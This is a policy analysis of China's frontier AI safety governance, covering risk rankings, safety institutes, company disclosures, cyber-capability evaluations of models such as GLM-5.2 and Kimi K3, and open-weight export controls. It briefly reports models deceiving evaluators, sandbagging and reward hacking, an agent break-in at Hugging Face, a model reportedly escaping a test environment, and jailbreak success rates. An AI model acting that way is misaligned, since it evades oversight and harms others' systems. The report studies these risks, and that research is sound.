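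CNA concludes that Chinese policymakers generally see AI as powerful but governable through standards, regulation and state oversight, which is a fair reading of most official texts. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised".

### How frontier risks rank

The clearest official-sounding ranking comes from CAICT, MIIT's research institute. Its report of 24 November 2025 ranked risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology behind it is. AI Safety in China summarises the ranking.

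| Priority | What CAICT puts there | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| High | Severe risks already present in current systems; no examples given | High severity and likelihood |
| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Fairly low severity, but high likelihood and mature technology |
| Medium to low | Self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Very high severity, but low near-term likelihood and immature technology |
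| Low | Uses still at the proof-of-concept stage, and threats of limited scope | Little harm so far |

The method therefore ranks a customer service bot that leaks data above a system that escapes human control. This has some justification, because a regulator with limited staff has to deal with harms that occur every week. But low likelihood and immature technology partly measure the same thing, so the method marks down future dangers twice. Waiting for the technology to mature may also leave too little time to prepare for an irreversible harm. CAICT partly recognised this and called for long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

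CAICT's judgement may since have changed, because it wrote nearly eight months before the Hugging Face attack and ten months before version 3.0. It was also ranking the risk of a self-aware AGI, and might rank an ordinary agent that cheats on a test higher. CAICT published test results for 15 coding models with the report, which suggests that its practical work leans towards cyber risk. The report did not discuss CBRN misuse at all, which surprised Concordia AI because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed those risks.

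Other CAICT work has a similar emphasis. In the preface to its *人工智能安全治理研究报告（2025年）*, CAICT calls for a "safety core" inside the "development flywheel" so that industry can grow sustainably. Its first AI safety benchmark, from April 2024, tested models for power-seeking and hostility to humanity. ChinAI points out that the update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only on hallucinations.

The central government's documents also cover AI risks unevenly. On 27 November 2025, the State Council Information Office released a white paper on arms control that described the risks involving AI and dual-use chemicals, which have both civilian and weapons uses, as "increasingly prominent". AI Safety in China believes this was the first policy document issued directly by the central government to make that point explicitly. However, the sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues mention no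 risks from AI. On military AI, the paper calls for human control of weapons and reaffirms that China will avoid an arms race.

The drafters may have mentioned chemical weapons but not pathogens simply to advertise a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had recently co-hosted with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The omission doesn't show that Beijing is unconcerned about pathogens, since other Chinese government bodies have discussed AI in connection with biological and nuclear risks, including TC260 in its frameworks. It does suggest that AI misuse was not a standard topic across China's arms control policy. Frontier risk was also not a prominent political subject at that month's World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. An expert committee there warned of threats to human survival, but the official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions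 barely mentioned AI and left out AI safety.

TC260's emergency response guidelines are the clearest example, because the committee issued them on 22 September 2025, only a week after it had written about AI competing with humanity for control. The guidelines set out how AI service providers should prepare for incidents, monitor for warning signs, contain the damage, notify regulators and learn from what happened. They cover harmful content, data security and cyberattacks, and divide incidents into four levels of severity. Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security is an example of the highest level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data is an example of the second-highest.

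The guidelines mention frontier risk only briefly, in a reference to AI that shares techniques for hacking or data theft. AI Safety in China found no reference to other dangerous misuse or to loss of control. It expects the reporting channels and response teams to be useful for frontier incidents later, which is plausible, since a company that has practised suspending a service can do so for any reason. Version 3.0 has since called for emergency response systems as part of preventing loss of control. In the 2025 guidelines, though, no incident type clearly covers an agent that breaks out of a test and attacks someone else's servers. The examples under cyberattacks, such as model tampering and denial of service, are attacks on the AI system.

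## Do Chinese companies and testers act on frontier risks?

TC260 relied on industry reports for its 2026 warning about models that deceive their evaluators. Chinese institutes test for such behaviour far more than they did in 2024. But there is little sign that any of them can require a company to submit a model before release, and Chinese companies publish no safety results for most of their models.

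### A network instead of an institute

Britain and the United States announced government AI safety institutes in November 2023. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. Its Chinese name ends in "research network", which describes it better than "association". *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews, describes a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the government-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT. CCID, another MIIT institute, is a surprising member because it mostly supports industrial development. The network's address and phone number are at Tsinghua.

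CnAISDA's job is to represent China in talks with foreign institutes and to advise the government. The British and American institutes do similar liaison work and also evaluate models, for example for skills that would help with biological or cyber attacks. In mid-2025, CnAISDA showed few signs of taking on such evaluations in China. Its leaders say that the government supports it. Singer and colleagues find this credible but could not establish CnAISDA's exact relationship with the government.

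After Chinese experts argued for a national institute at a Beijing conference in June 2024, several groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be bidding to become it. Politics explains the choice of a network, which spared the government from picking one of them. Singer and colleagues think officials backed it mostly because they wanted to take part in international discussions. But some of the people involved are plainly worried about AI. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, told the World AI Conference in 2024 that people would be "eliminated" if they did nothing about it.

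By July 2026, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society thought that China had divided AI safety work among several institutions, and that foreigners looking for a single Chinese institute were asking the wrong question. In his contribution to Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, he writes that Shanghai builds the systems for testing models, while Tsinghua and the Beijing AI Safety Institute work out which risks to test for and how governments should respond. He considers this division deliberate because China governs semiconductors and biotechnology in the same way. He thinks the remaining challenge is to combine these strengths into a trusted national capability for testing frontier models. Several institutes can test models as well as one can, but the harder problem is that no particular body in a network has to decide when a model is too dangerous to release.

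Shanghai AI Lab probably has the strongest technical team. It trains large models itself, so its staff know how to examine a model's internals as well as its outputs, and its OpenCompass platform covers hundreds of benchmarks. But the lab is also supported by the government and may judge its competitors' products. Triolo found little public evidence that it can legally demand early access to models from Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval.

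The lab can influence national standards through its director, Zhou Bowen, who chairs TC260's AI safety working group. Before March 2026, TC260 had handled AI mainly in a group that also covered quantum computing. AI Safety in China reported that, at the new group's first meeting, Zhou called for work on frontier risks before they arrive and for countries to explore recognising each other's test results. TC260's list of priorities a few days later included agents, guardrails, companion services and data protection, but no standard specifically for testing whether a model could help with weapons.

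### The commitments of December 2024

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺), an initiative of the AI Industry Alliance. They promised to create safety teams, red-team their models for severe threats, strengthen data security and be open about what their models can and cannot do.

The alliance presented this as a domestic initiative, but *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) points out that the text closely resembles the commitments that developers from several countries made at the Seoul AI summit earlier that year. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul. Its chief executive said there that safety might not be the most pressing problem but was extremely important and needed advance preparation.

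Outsiders can judge compliance only from what the companies publish, and the early record was poor. Concordia AI's 2025 review covered 13 leading Chinese developers up to June, half a year after the signing. According to ZDNet Korea's *말로만 끝내지 않는 中…AI 안전 논문 폭증에 연구그룹 '3배' 늘었다* (2025), nine had issued technical reports, and three of those gave specific safety results. None gave results on CBRN misuse or loss of control.

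Over the same period, Chinese institutions went from publishing an average of 11 frontier safety papers a month to 26 within a year, including work on detecting deception by models. The country therefore had people who knew how to run these tests. Either the companies did not run them on their own products or they kept the results private.

In early February 2026, 13 companies signed a second set of commitments, this time on agent safety. They signed at about the same time as MIIT's first warning about OpenClaw and before the wave of official concern in March, so the alliance was not simply reacting to that concern.

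### Yellow lines and red lines

A promise to test a model leaves open what the company will do if the result is bad. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI addressed this in 2025 with their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It covers seven areas of risk:

- cyber offence
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research and development that escapes human control
- deception and scheming
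- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

Some of these risks need more than one kind of test. AI45Lab, the Shanghai lab's safety research project, classes both dishonesty under pressure and "sandbagging" (deliberately underperforming in a test) as scheming. For self-replication, it distinguishes a model's ability to copy itself from its tendency to do so.

The framework gives each risk two thresholds. The yellow line is an early warning, and the red line marks a level of risk that the framework defines as intolerable. A model below both is in the green zone, where the developer can release it normally and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, the developer should add safeguards and limit deployment. Crossing the red line means suspending development, deployment or both.

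American frontier developers have adopted policies with a similar logic. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development and deployment among their usual contents. The important difference is that American policies, however weak, are companies' promises about their own models, while the Chinese framework is advice from a laboratory and a consultancy. China's big commercial developers have not published equivalents. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), with evidence up to June, found no published safety framework at Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Z.ai.

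When the Shanghai lab first tested existing models against the thresholds, every recent frontier model was in the green or yellow zone and none crossed a red line. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the tests in February 2026. The earlier result is no longer very reassuring, because cyber capabilities have advanced since then. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working attacks for them without human guidance, according to the Future of Life Institute.

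### Concordia AI's risk monitor

One-off tests like these quickly go out of date, so Concordia AI began its Frontier AI Risk Monitor in late 2025. It follows 15 developers, American as well as Chinese, in four domains: cyber offence, biological risk, chemical risk and loss of control. The monitor calculates a risk index from scores for a model's capability in the dangerous field, which raise the index, and scores for how safely it behaves, which lower it. A model with an expert's knowledge of chemistry that nearly always refuses to help with weapons can therefore have a lower index than a less capable model.

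The index gives models credit for their safeguards, so its reliability depends on how well those safeguards work. Users may be able to remove them from an open-weight model, in which case the capability score alone is a better measure of the danger.

In the third quarter of 2025, the highest index for any model was well above its level a year earlier in all four domains. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* gives the increases:

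| Domain | Rise in the highest risk index over one year |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | 50% |
| Biological risk | 38% |
| Cyber offence | 31% |
| Chemical risk | 17% |

Industry averages can hide large differences between companies. The risk index for the GPT and Claude models stayed low in every domain, and since these models were among the most capable, their safeguards must be a large part of the reason. DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax had early peaks in cyber offence risk and then improved.

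In May, Concordia AI reported a clearer split between the two dangers in the first quarter of 2026, with safeguards against misuse improving while safety on loss of control stagnated. This roughly fits the incentives in China. A developer can train a model to refuse a request for malware, and the CAC's registration tests already reward refusals, but no regulator asks for evidence that a model will accept being shut down. These incentives cannot fully explain the results, though, because the monitor also covers American companies, which do not have to register with the CAC.

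Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of its risk monitor at the World AI Conference on 19 July 2026. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. That is a far bigger change than in 2025, but scores from the two versions may not be comparable. The threshold has no legal effect.

Concordia AI runs the monitor and publishes the results itself. It also earns consulting fees from companies, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the industry, though reporting a severalfold rise in risk doesn't obviously serve that interest.

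### CAICT's tests of coding models

CAICT's most detailed published tests concern cyber misuse. In July 2025 it assessed 15 open-source coding models (nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek) and published the full results that November. The testers asked the models to write code from a description, rewrite existing code, and explain code in words.

The first task produced the most worrying results. People without expert knowledge obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. When testers used advanced methods to get around safeguards, the models rejected fewer than 40% of requests. In the second task, models resisted malicious rewriting only 53.7% of the time. The third task revealed errors, but CAICT thought it offered less scope for misuse. Overall, CAICT rated two models high-risk, nine medium, three low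 and one "controllable".

These are serious tests, and the results are unflattering to three of China's best-known developers. But ChinAI notes that CAICT mostly anonymises the results, so a company choosing a coding model cannot tell which two to avoid, and their developers face little public pressure to fix them. CAICT, a state institute, recruits companies for its tests through the AI Industry Alliance. It may withhold their names because companies that expected public embarrassment might not volunteer.

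CAICT measured what a model would do for a person with bad intentions, while PACEbench, a benchmark from Shanghai AI Lab and two partners, tests whether a model can carry out an attack by itself. The researchers tried seven frontier models on networks with several machines and real defences. The models managed some simple tasks, did much worse on complex networks, and never got past a real defence such as a web application firewall. In late 2025 the researchers concluded that current models did not pose a significant threat in real-world attacks. Mythos made that conclusion out of date within months.

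In version 2.0 of its own benchmark, from February 2026, CAICT also added frontier safety, which covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. The year's first results covered only agents on phones and other devices. These agents seldom produced harmful content, but many failed to refuse malicious tasks reliably. CAICT then invited companies to register for tests in June and July, and said it would then issue certificates and publicise the results. According to AI Safety in China, the test categories for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark, and it was unclear when the frontier tests would follow.

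CAICT has noted that foreign evaluations focus more on frontier risks, while Chinese ones focus on whether a model complies with Chinese laws, policies and values. For example, in a joint test, CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group found that 6% of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 model touched on sensitive categories, and called this "a new type of content security risk". A frontier safety researcher would be more likely to check the same reasoning for signs that the model was planning to deceive someone.

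### What companies disclose before a release

The largest count of Chinese disclosures comes from SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, which reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine (1.1%) had one at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models, even though it used an undemanding standard that accepted tests of toxicity, privacy or refusals as well as dangerous capabilities.

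The 3.6% figure probably makes the companies look somewhat worse than they are. It gives a minor variant from 2021 the same weight as a flagship model from 2026, and SemiAnalysis gave no equivalent count for American developers, who also release many minor models. A second finding, which doesn't depend on how models are counted, is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests of dangerous capabilities that covered cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published system cards or similar safety reports for some of their major launches.

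The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index is the newest comparison that grades companies from both countries by the same method. Seven outside experts, including Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing AI Safety Institute, assessed nine companies on 37 indicators. The table gives each company's overall grade and its grades in three of the six categories.

| Company | Base | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Information sharing |
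|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | US | C | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | UK, US-owned | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | US | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | D- | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | US | F | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | China | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | F | F | F | D- |

All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which covers dangerous-capability tests and outside testing before release. Their overall grades show less of a national pattern, since xAI and Mistral also failed and xAI scored below both Z.ai and Alibaba. Three companies account for most of the American advantage. The reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba a little credit for frameworks they had not published, largely because Chinese regulations apply to the companies.

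The grades rely heavily on public documents, so a company that tests thoroughly but doesn't disclose it will score badly. The institute sent companies a survey to fill such gaps. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer it, and neither did xAI or Mistral. Z.ai did, and the institute found it more transparent than its Chinese peers, with some useful measures for responding to incidents and limiting threats from models used internally. Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk. A less worried panel might have given every company a higher grade, but would probably have ranked them in a similar order.

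In the autumn of 2026, some Chinese companies seemed to be doing more about frontier risks. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. In October, Concordia AI reported that ByteDance had a new safety department, and it described how DeepSeek tries to prevent "reward hacking", in which an agent gets a high score without doing its task. Later that month it covered efforts to curb the use of Moonshot AI's Kimi models in cyberattacks. These steps take staff time and may drive away some customers, so they are better evidence of concern than a signed commitment. But having a safety department doesn't show who can stop a release. The Future of Life Institute could not work that out even for Google DeepMind, which publishes far more.

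### Publication and private reporting

Sceptics can fairly object that a commitment to red-teaming proves little if nobody outside the company sees the results. Defenders of the Chinese system reply that companies there answer to regulators rather than the public. That reply is consistent with Zhang Linghan's account, in which Chinese frontier regulation relies partly on developers reporting to the government. SemiAnalysis also accepts that companies could have run tests without publishing the results.

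The reply is convincing for content risks, because companies give the CAC test results when they register chatbots, and the public rarely sees those results. It is much weaker for frontier risks. No binding rule requires companies to test for them, so there may be no results to report.

Alvin Graylin, another contributor to Graylin and colleagues, adds to the doubt. He left the 2026 World AI Conference with the impression that Chinese labs generally treat safety as a matter of compliance and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities. A company that tests only what the rules require would have little to tell the government about loss of control. His account rests on private conversations with developers and may already be somewhat dated, since ByteDance and others took their safety steps later.

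Another explanation, which several developers gave Graylin, is that American chip controls leave them too little computing power for safety tests. This is plausible for large evaluations of agents, which need a lot of it, but it doesn't explain why companies publish so few of the results they do have.

Publishing a safety framework doesn't prove good conduct either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the published frameworks of twelve developers and found commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would score only 54%, and the median score was about a third of that. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached a dangerous limit.

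But the institute could document that retreat because the companies had published their promises. If a Chinese developer abandoned a similar internal rule, perhaps only the developer and a few officials would know. Private reports to the CAC might still make the models safer, but they would not help a foreign government decide whether to trust those models unless Beijing shared what it had learned.

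## Will China restrict its open-weight models?

Most of the safety steps that Chinese companies have taken so far have required little sacrifice. Keeping a strong model's weights private would require more, because free downloads have won Chinese developers much of their foreign following, and Beijing has built part of its diplomacy on open models. Whether China restricts open release is therefore a good test of whether it will accept losses to reduce the risks of frontier AI.

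### Why a release is final

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. A developer that keeps them private runs the model on its own servers, where it can watch for misuse, ban users, improve weak safeguards or withdraw the model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights, because anyone can copy the files, share them and run them on their own machine.

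A downloaded model is still trained to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) warns in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that its safeguard tests only measure how easily someone can misuse a model by typing requests, and that a user who alters the weights could get more help with harmful requests.

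### What Beijing gains from open weights

*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) attributes Beijing's support for open release largely to a shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind. When a Chinese company publishes its weights, developers around the world improve the model at their own expense, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to it.

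Open models have also spread Chinese technology abroad. Chinese open models overtook American ones in downloads in 2025, and developers have made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face alone. Access to models is the main thing WAICO, which has 29 founding members, can offer developing countries. The legal scholar Zhang Huibin expects countries that adopt the models to accept Chinese technical standards as well.

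Beijing also wants independence from suppliers. A ministry that uses a foreign chatbot sends its data abroad and can lose the service at any time. Ministries, banks and the army can run an open-weight model offline and train it further on classified material. Open weights can therefore count as a gain for *anquan* in the sense of state security.

Open-weight models are also useful for defence. Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in by OpenAI's agents after guardrails stopped American models from helping, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

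Chinese companies can have commercial reasons to open their models or to keep them closed. A product director at Z.ai said that American customers would not accept a Chinese company's hosted service unless the company was open. But ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has held back one of its best Qwen models to sell access to it. A company's decision to keep a model closed may therefore have nothing to do with safety.

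A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little, because few people have the computing power to run the best models at a scale that would threaten China, and the United States already has better models. This argument is unconvincing for hacking, because a criminal group could afford to run many attacks. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 at advertised prices, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

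### GLM-5.2 and the shrinking gap

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June 2026. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that enthusiasts soon claimed the model matched Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agent tasks. In the same week as the release, leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats.

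Government testers at CAISI gave a more restrained assessment. On 8 July, they called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but rated its general ability on par with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The model usually refused when testers openly asked for help with a cyberattack, even when they used known jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working attack step by step without an openly malicious request. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

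AISI used two tests to measure how far open models trail closed ones. In the first, it gave GLM-5.2 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and the model did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In the second, it had the model attack a simulated company network, where a complete attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. From these results, AISI estimates that leading open models trail by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

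By this estimate, defenders have about half a year to prepare before a closed model's hacking skills become available for download, but the estimate may not hold. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence than the short-task results, and its networks had no active defenders. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched also came out before April 2026, when Mythos and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. Nobody yet knew how long open models would take to match those jumps.

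### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. The British and American institutes released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot published the model's weights. The table gives their main results. Two details about the comparison models come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

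| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on ExploitBench, which asks for working attacks on 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model could run any code it chose | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Steps completed in the 32-step network attack | 11 on average | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |

K3 was thus well behind the American leaders, but it completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. Only four publicly released models, all closed, had done so before. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so the table compares ability, and a member of the public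 would get less help from those models than the table suggests. The evaluation was also small, because Moonshot's hosting of K3 limited which tests the institutes could run.

In August, an American security firm claimed that K3 had got past a test environment's restrictions, and neither Moonshot nor AISI immediately commented, according to The Straits Times' *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*.

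Moonshot published the weights four days after the evaluation. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, had already written that he was surprised Beijing still allowed open release of such a capable model.

### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Z.ai announced its next model, GLM-5.3, after the Hugging Face attack and said that this time it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In the meantime, it would test and strengthen its controls and give access only to selected security partners. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reported that, among the models it tested on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 came third, behind those two.

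The two-week delay was a real but small concession. Users could remove any safeguards Z.ai added in that time soon after release, and the company admitted that it could not control how people modified the model. The delay was more useful to defenders, because it gave developers time to repair flaws before attackers could use the model. Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws in other people's software. But Z.ai had also deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, and warning that a model is almost too good at hacking is a good way to advertise it to security firms.

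Moonshot went further on 24 October, when it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed cyber-related data, including the practice environments, from the model's training while keeping its general coding skills. On the company's own hacking test, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* notes that nobody had independently verified the results. Moonshot promised to release the weights by 4 November.

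This kind of precaution can still work after a model's weights are published, because removing the model's refusals does not give it skills it never learned. Someone with enough money and data could still train it in those skills. The filtering doubled the failure rate on Moonshot's test, from 9.5% to 19%, but K3.1 Pro was still better at hacking than its predecessor. Moonshot also aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", but this rules out very little as long as closed American models are ahead.

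The company may also have acted for reasons other than concern. Eight days earlier, the government had proposed a ban on exporting some kinds of AI hacking technology.

### Signals from Beijing

At the World AI Conference on 17 July, the day after K3's launch, Xi Jinping urged his audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source" (The Wire China, 2026). In the same speech he called for human control of AI, which is hard to reconcile with open release because no government can recall a published model.

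Chinese scholars have proposed what they call tiered governance. At a roundtable held in May by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three levels. Developers would only have to file basic, general-purpose open technology with regulators. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and be subject to export controls. Technology that bears on national security would normally stay closed or be opened only within strict limits.

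Huang Li, another scholar, wants a list of models whose weights nobody may publish. The list would include any model that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Her proposal is much closer to frontier safety than Chen's, because it restricts models based on what they can do. Taken literally, though, the clause on system flaws would probably prohibit publishing the weights of every strong coding model.

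Cheung and Wang argued in August that Beijing was "converging" on tiered governance. That word overstates their evidence, which came mostly from scholars and a commentary account run by the state broadcaster, CCTV. They acknowledged that no such system was yet in law.

Reuters reported on 7 July that the Ministry of Commerce had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Officials also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law, which would do more to protect trade secrets than to protect the public from a dangerous model. The CCTV account later said that work on the export rules had begun in the first half of the year, so neither K3 nor the Hugging Face attack can have prompted it.

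### The export controls of October 2026

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. Twenty-three of them concern AI. The table is based on the summary in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) by Akin, an international law firm.

| AI technology in the draft | Proposed rule |
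|---|---|
| Malicious-code generation above set thresholds that could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | Ban |
| Models offered as services after training on China's "core data" | Ban |
| High-performance agents used in highly sensitive settings, such as defence | Ban |
| Certain systems for checking whether media are authentic, linked to cross-border data | Ban |
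| Weights, source code, architecture and other core technology of the largest or highest-ranked models | Licence |
| Models offered as services after training on "important data", a less sensitive category | Licence |
| AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities above set benchmarks | Licence |
| Agent technology for planning, tool use and collaboration above set thresholds | Licence |
| Some chip designs, and technology for running clusters of over 10,000 AI chips | Licence |
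| High-performance detection of synthetic media, hidden data in images and video, voice recognition, and translation of Chinese and minority languages | Licence |

The draft covers open weights. A model's core technology would need a licence if the model was trained with at least 10^26 floating-point operations, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on certain measures. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), no released Chinese model had reached the computing threshold by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth of that amount. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, exceeded the size threshold.

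But the draft treats publication leniently. It exempts technology that is already public, whether as open source or in academic papers, so it does not cover K3's weights. For new releases in the licensed categories, the ministry plans "automatic authorization", which it says will let a company report an export and proceed almost at once. Foreigners could still use a restricted model through a website, an app or a programming interface without a licence, but installing it on servers abroad would count as an export.

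The banned categories receive no automatic authorization. This could matter if officials classify a general model under malicious-code generation. Colville reports in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that the criteria for that category include self-replication and escape from isolated test environments. A developer with such a model would have no lawful way to publish its weights abroad, though the draft does not specify who would run the tests.

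The licensing system was not yet in force in late November. Akin still described it as a proposal on 20 November, five days after the deadline for comments. But since 16 October, companies have had to register before they export any listed technology. The ministry has never before introduced a registration duty together with a draft list. The registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases.

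Early practice seems to have been lenient. On 22 October, the CCTV account announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration, published models as open source and authorised their use overseas. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) calls this an approval, but the post it quotes mentions only completed procedures. The post also named no models or destination countries, as Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) points out, so outsiders cannot tell whether either company had submitted anything near the thresholds.

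Colville expects open release to continue and the ministry to be more interested in monitoring it than obstructing it. He also sees new leverage for officials, who can delay even an automatic licence. For goods, an automatic licence usually takes ten working days. In 2025 the ministry disrupted world supplies of rare earths largely by processing ordinary licences slowly.

### Safety or commerce?

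The Ministry of Commerce says the controls are about safety. Its spokesperson spoke of "the safety and controllability" of AI, keeping it under human control, and the danger that non-state actors could use it to attack critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The proposed ban on hacking technology fits that explanation, as does a proposed ban elsewhere in the draft on exporting certain techniques for modifying pathogens.

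Much of the rest looks like industrial policy. The same draft covers solar cells and the ownership of gene-therapy platforms, and one consultant told the newspaper that Beijing was targeting industries where China has a growing advantage. Beijing also seems to care who owns the technology. Companies must now register any transfer of control over listed technology to a foreigner, after Beijing reversed Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent start-up with Chinese roots.

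The thresholds for large models also fit a commercial motive better than a fear of misuse. A model can enter the world's top ten through heavy use or efficient training, neither of which makes it dangerous. Size is an equally poor guide to danger. No Z.ai model had two trillion parameters in October, so the size rule would not have covered GLM-5.3, whose hacking ability had worried its own developer, although the ranking or vulnerability rules might have. The ministry also proposes the easiest procedure for publication, the one kind of export that it can never reverse. If it mainly feared misuse, one would expect publication to face the strictest test.

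The exemption for hosted services is harder to interpret. It protects Chinese companies' income, but it also makes sense for safety, because a company that hosts a model can monitor its users and cut off their access. ChinaTalk adds that Xi himself does not separate the two motives, since he said in 2020 that protecting intellectual property bears on national security.

The evidence so far suggests that commerce and state security are the main reasons for the national controls. Safety is a stronger concern in the hacking provisions and in the steps Z.ai and Moonshot took themselves. A general ban on open weights seems unlikely while Beijing gains so much from them. Selective delays are more likely, especially for models with strong cyber capabilities.

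How officials handle individual cases should make their motives clearer. The registration form covers the recipient, the end use and the secrecy grade, among other things, but no published account of it mentions tests for dangerous capabilities. If licensing officers start requesting such tests, and delay a small model that is good at hacking while approving a larger, safer one, that will strongly support the safety explanation. If they mostly block sales to foreign owners, or block the release of a model's weights but let the company sell access to the model without asking how it will prevent misuse, the commercial explanation will look more plausible.

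Domestic rules would be even stronger evidence that China is concerned about safety. Export controls cover only what leaves the country, but a hacking model can also do damage in China. A requirement to test models before publishing their weights anywhere, including on Chinese platforms, would slow China's own industry and bring the government no obvious trade advantage.

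## How do the United States, Europe and other powers see the same risks?

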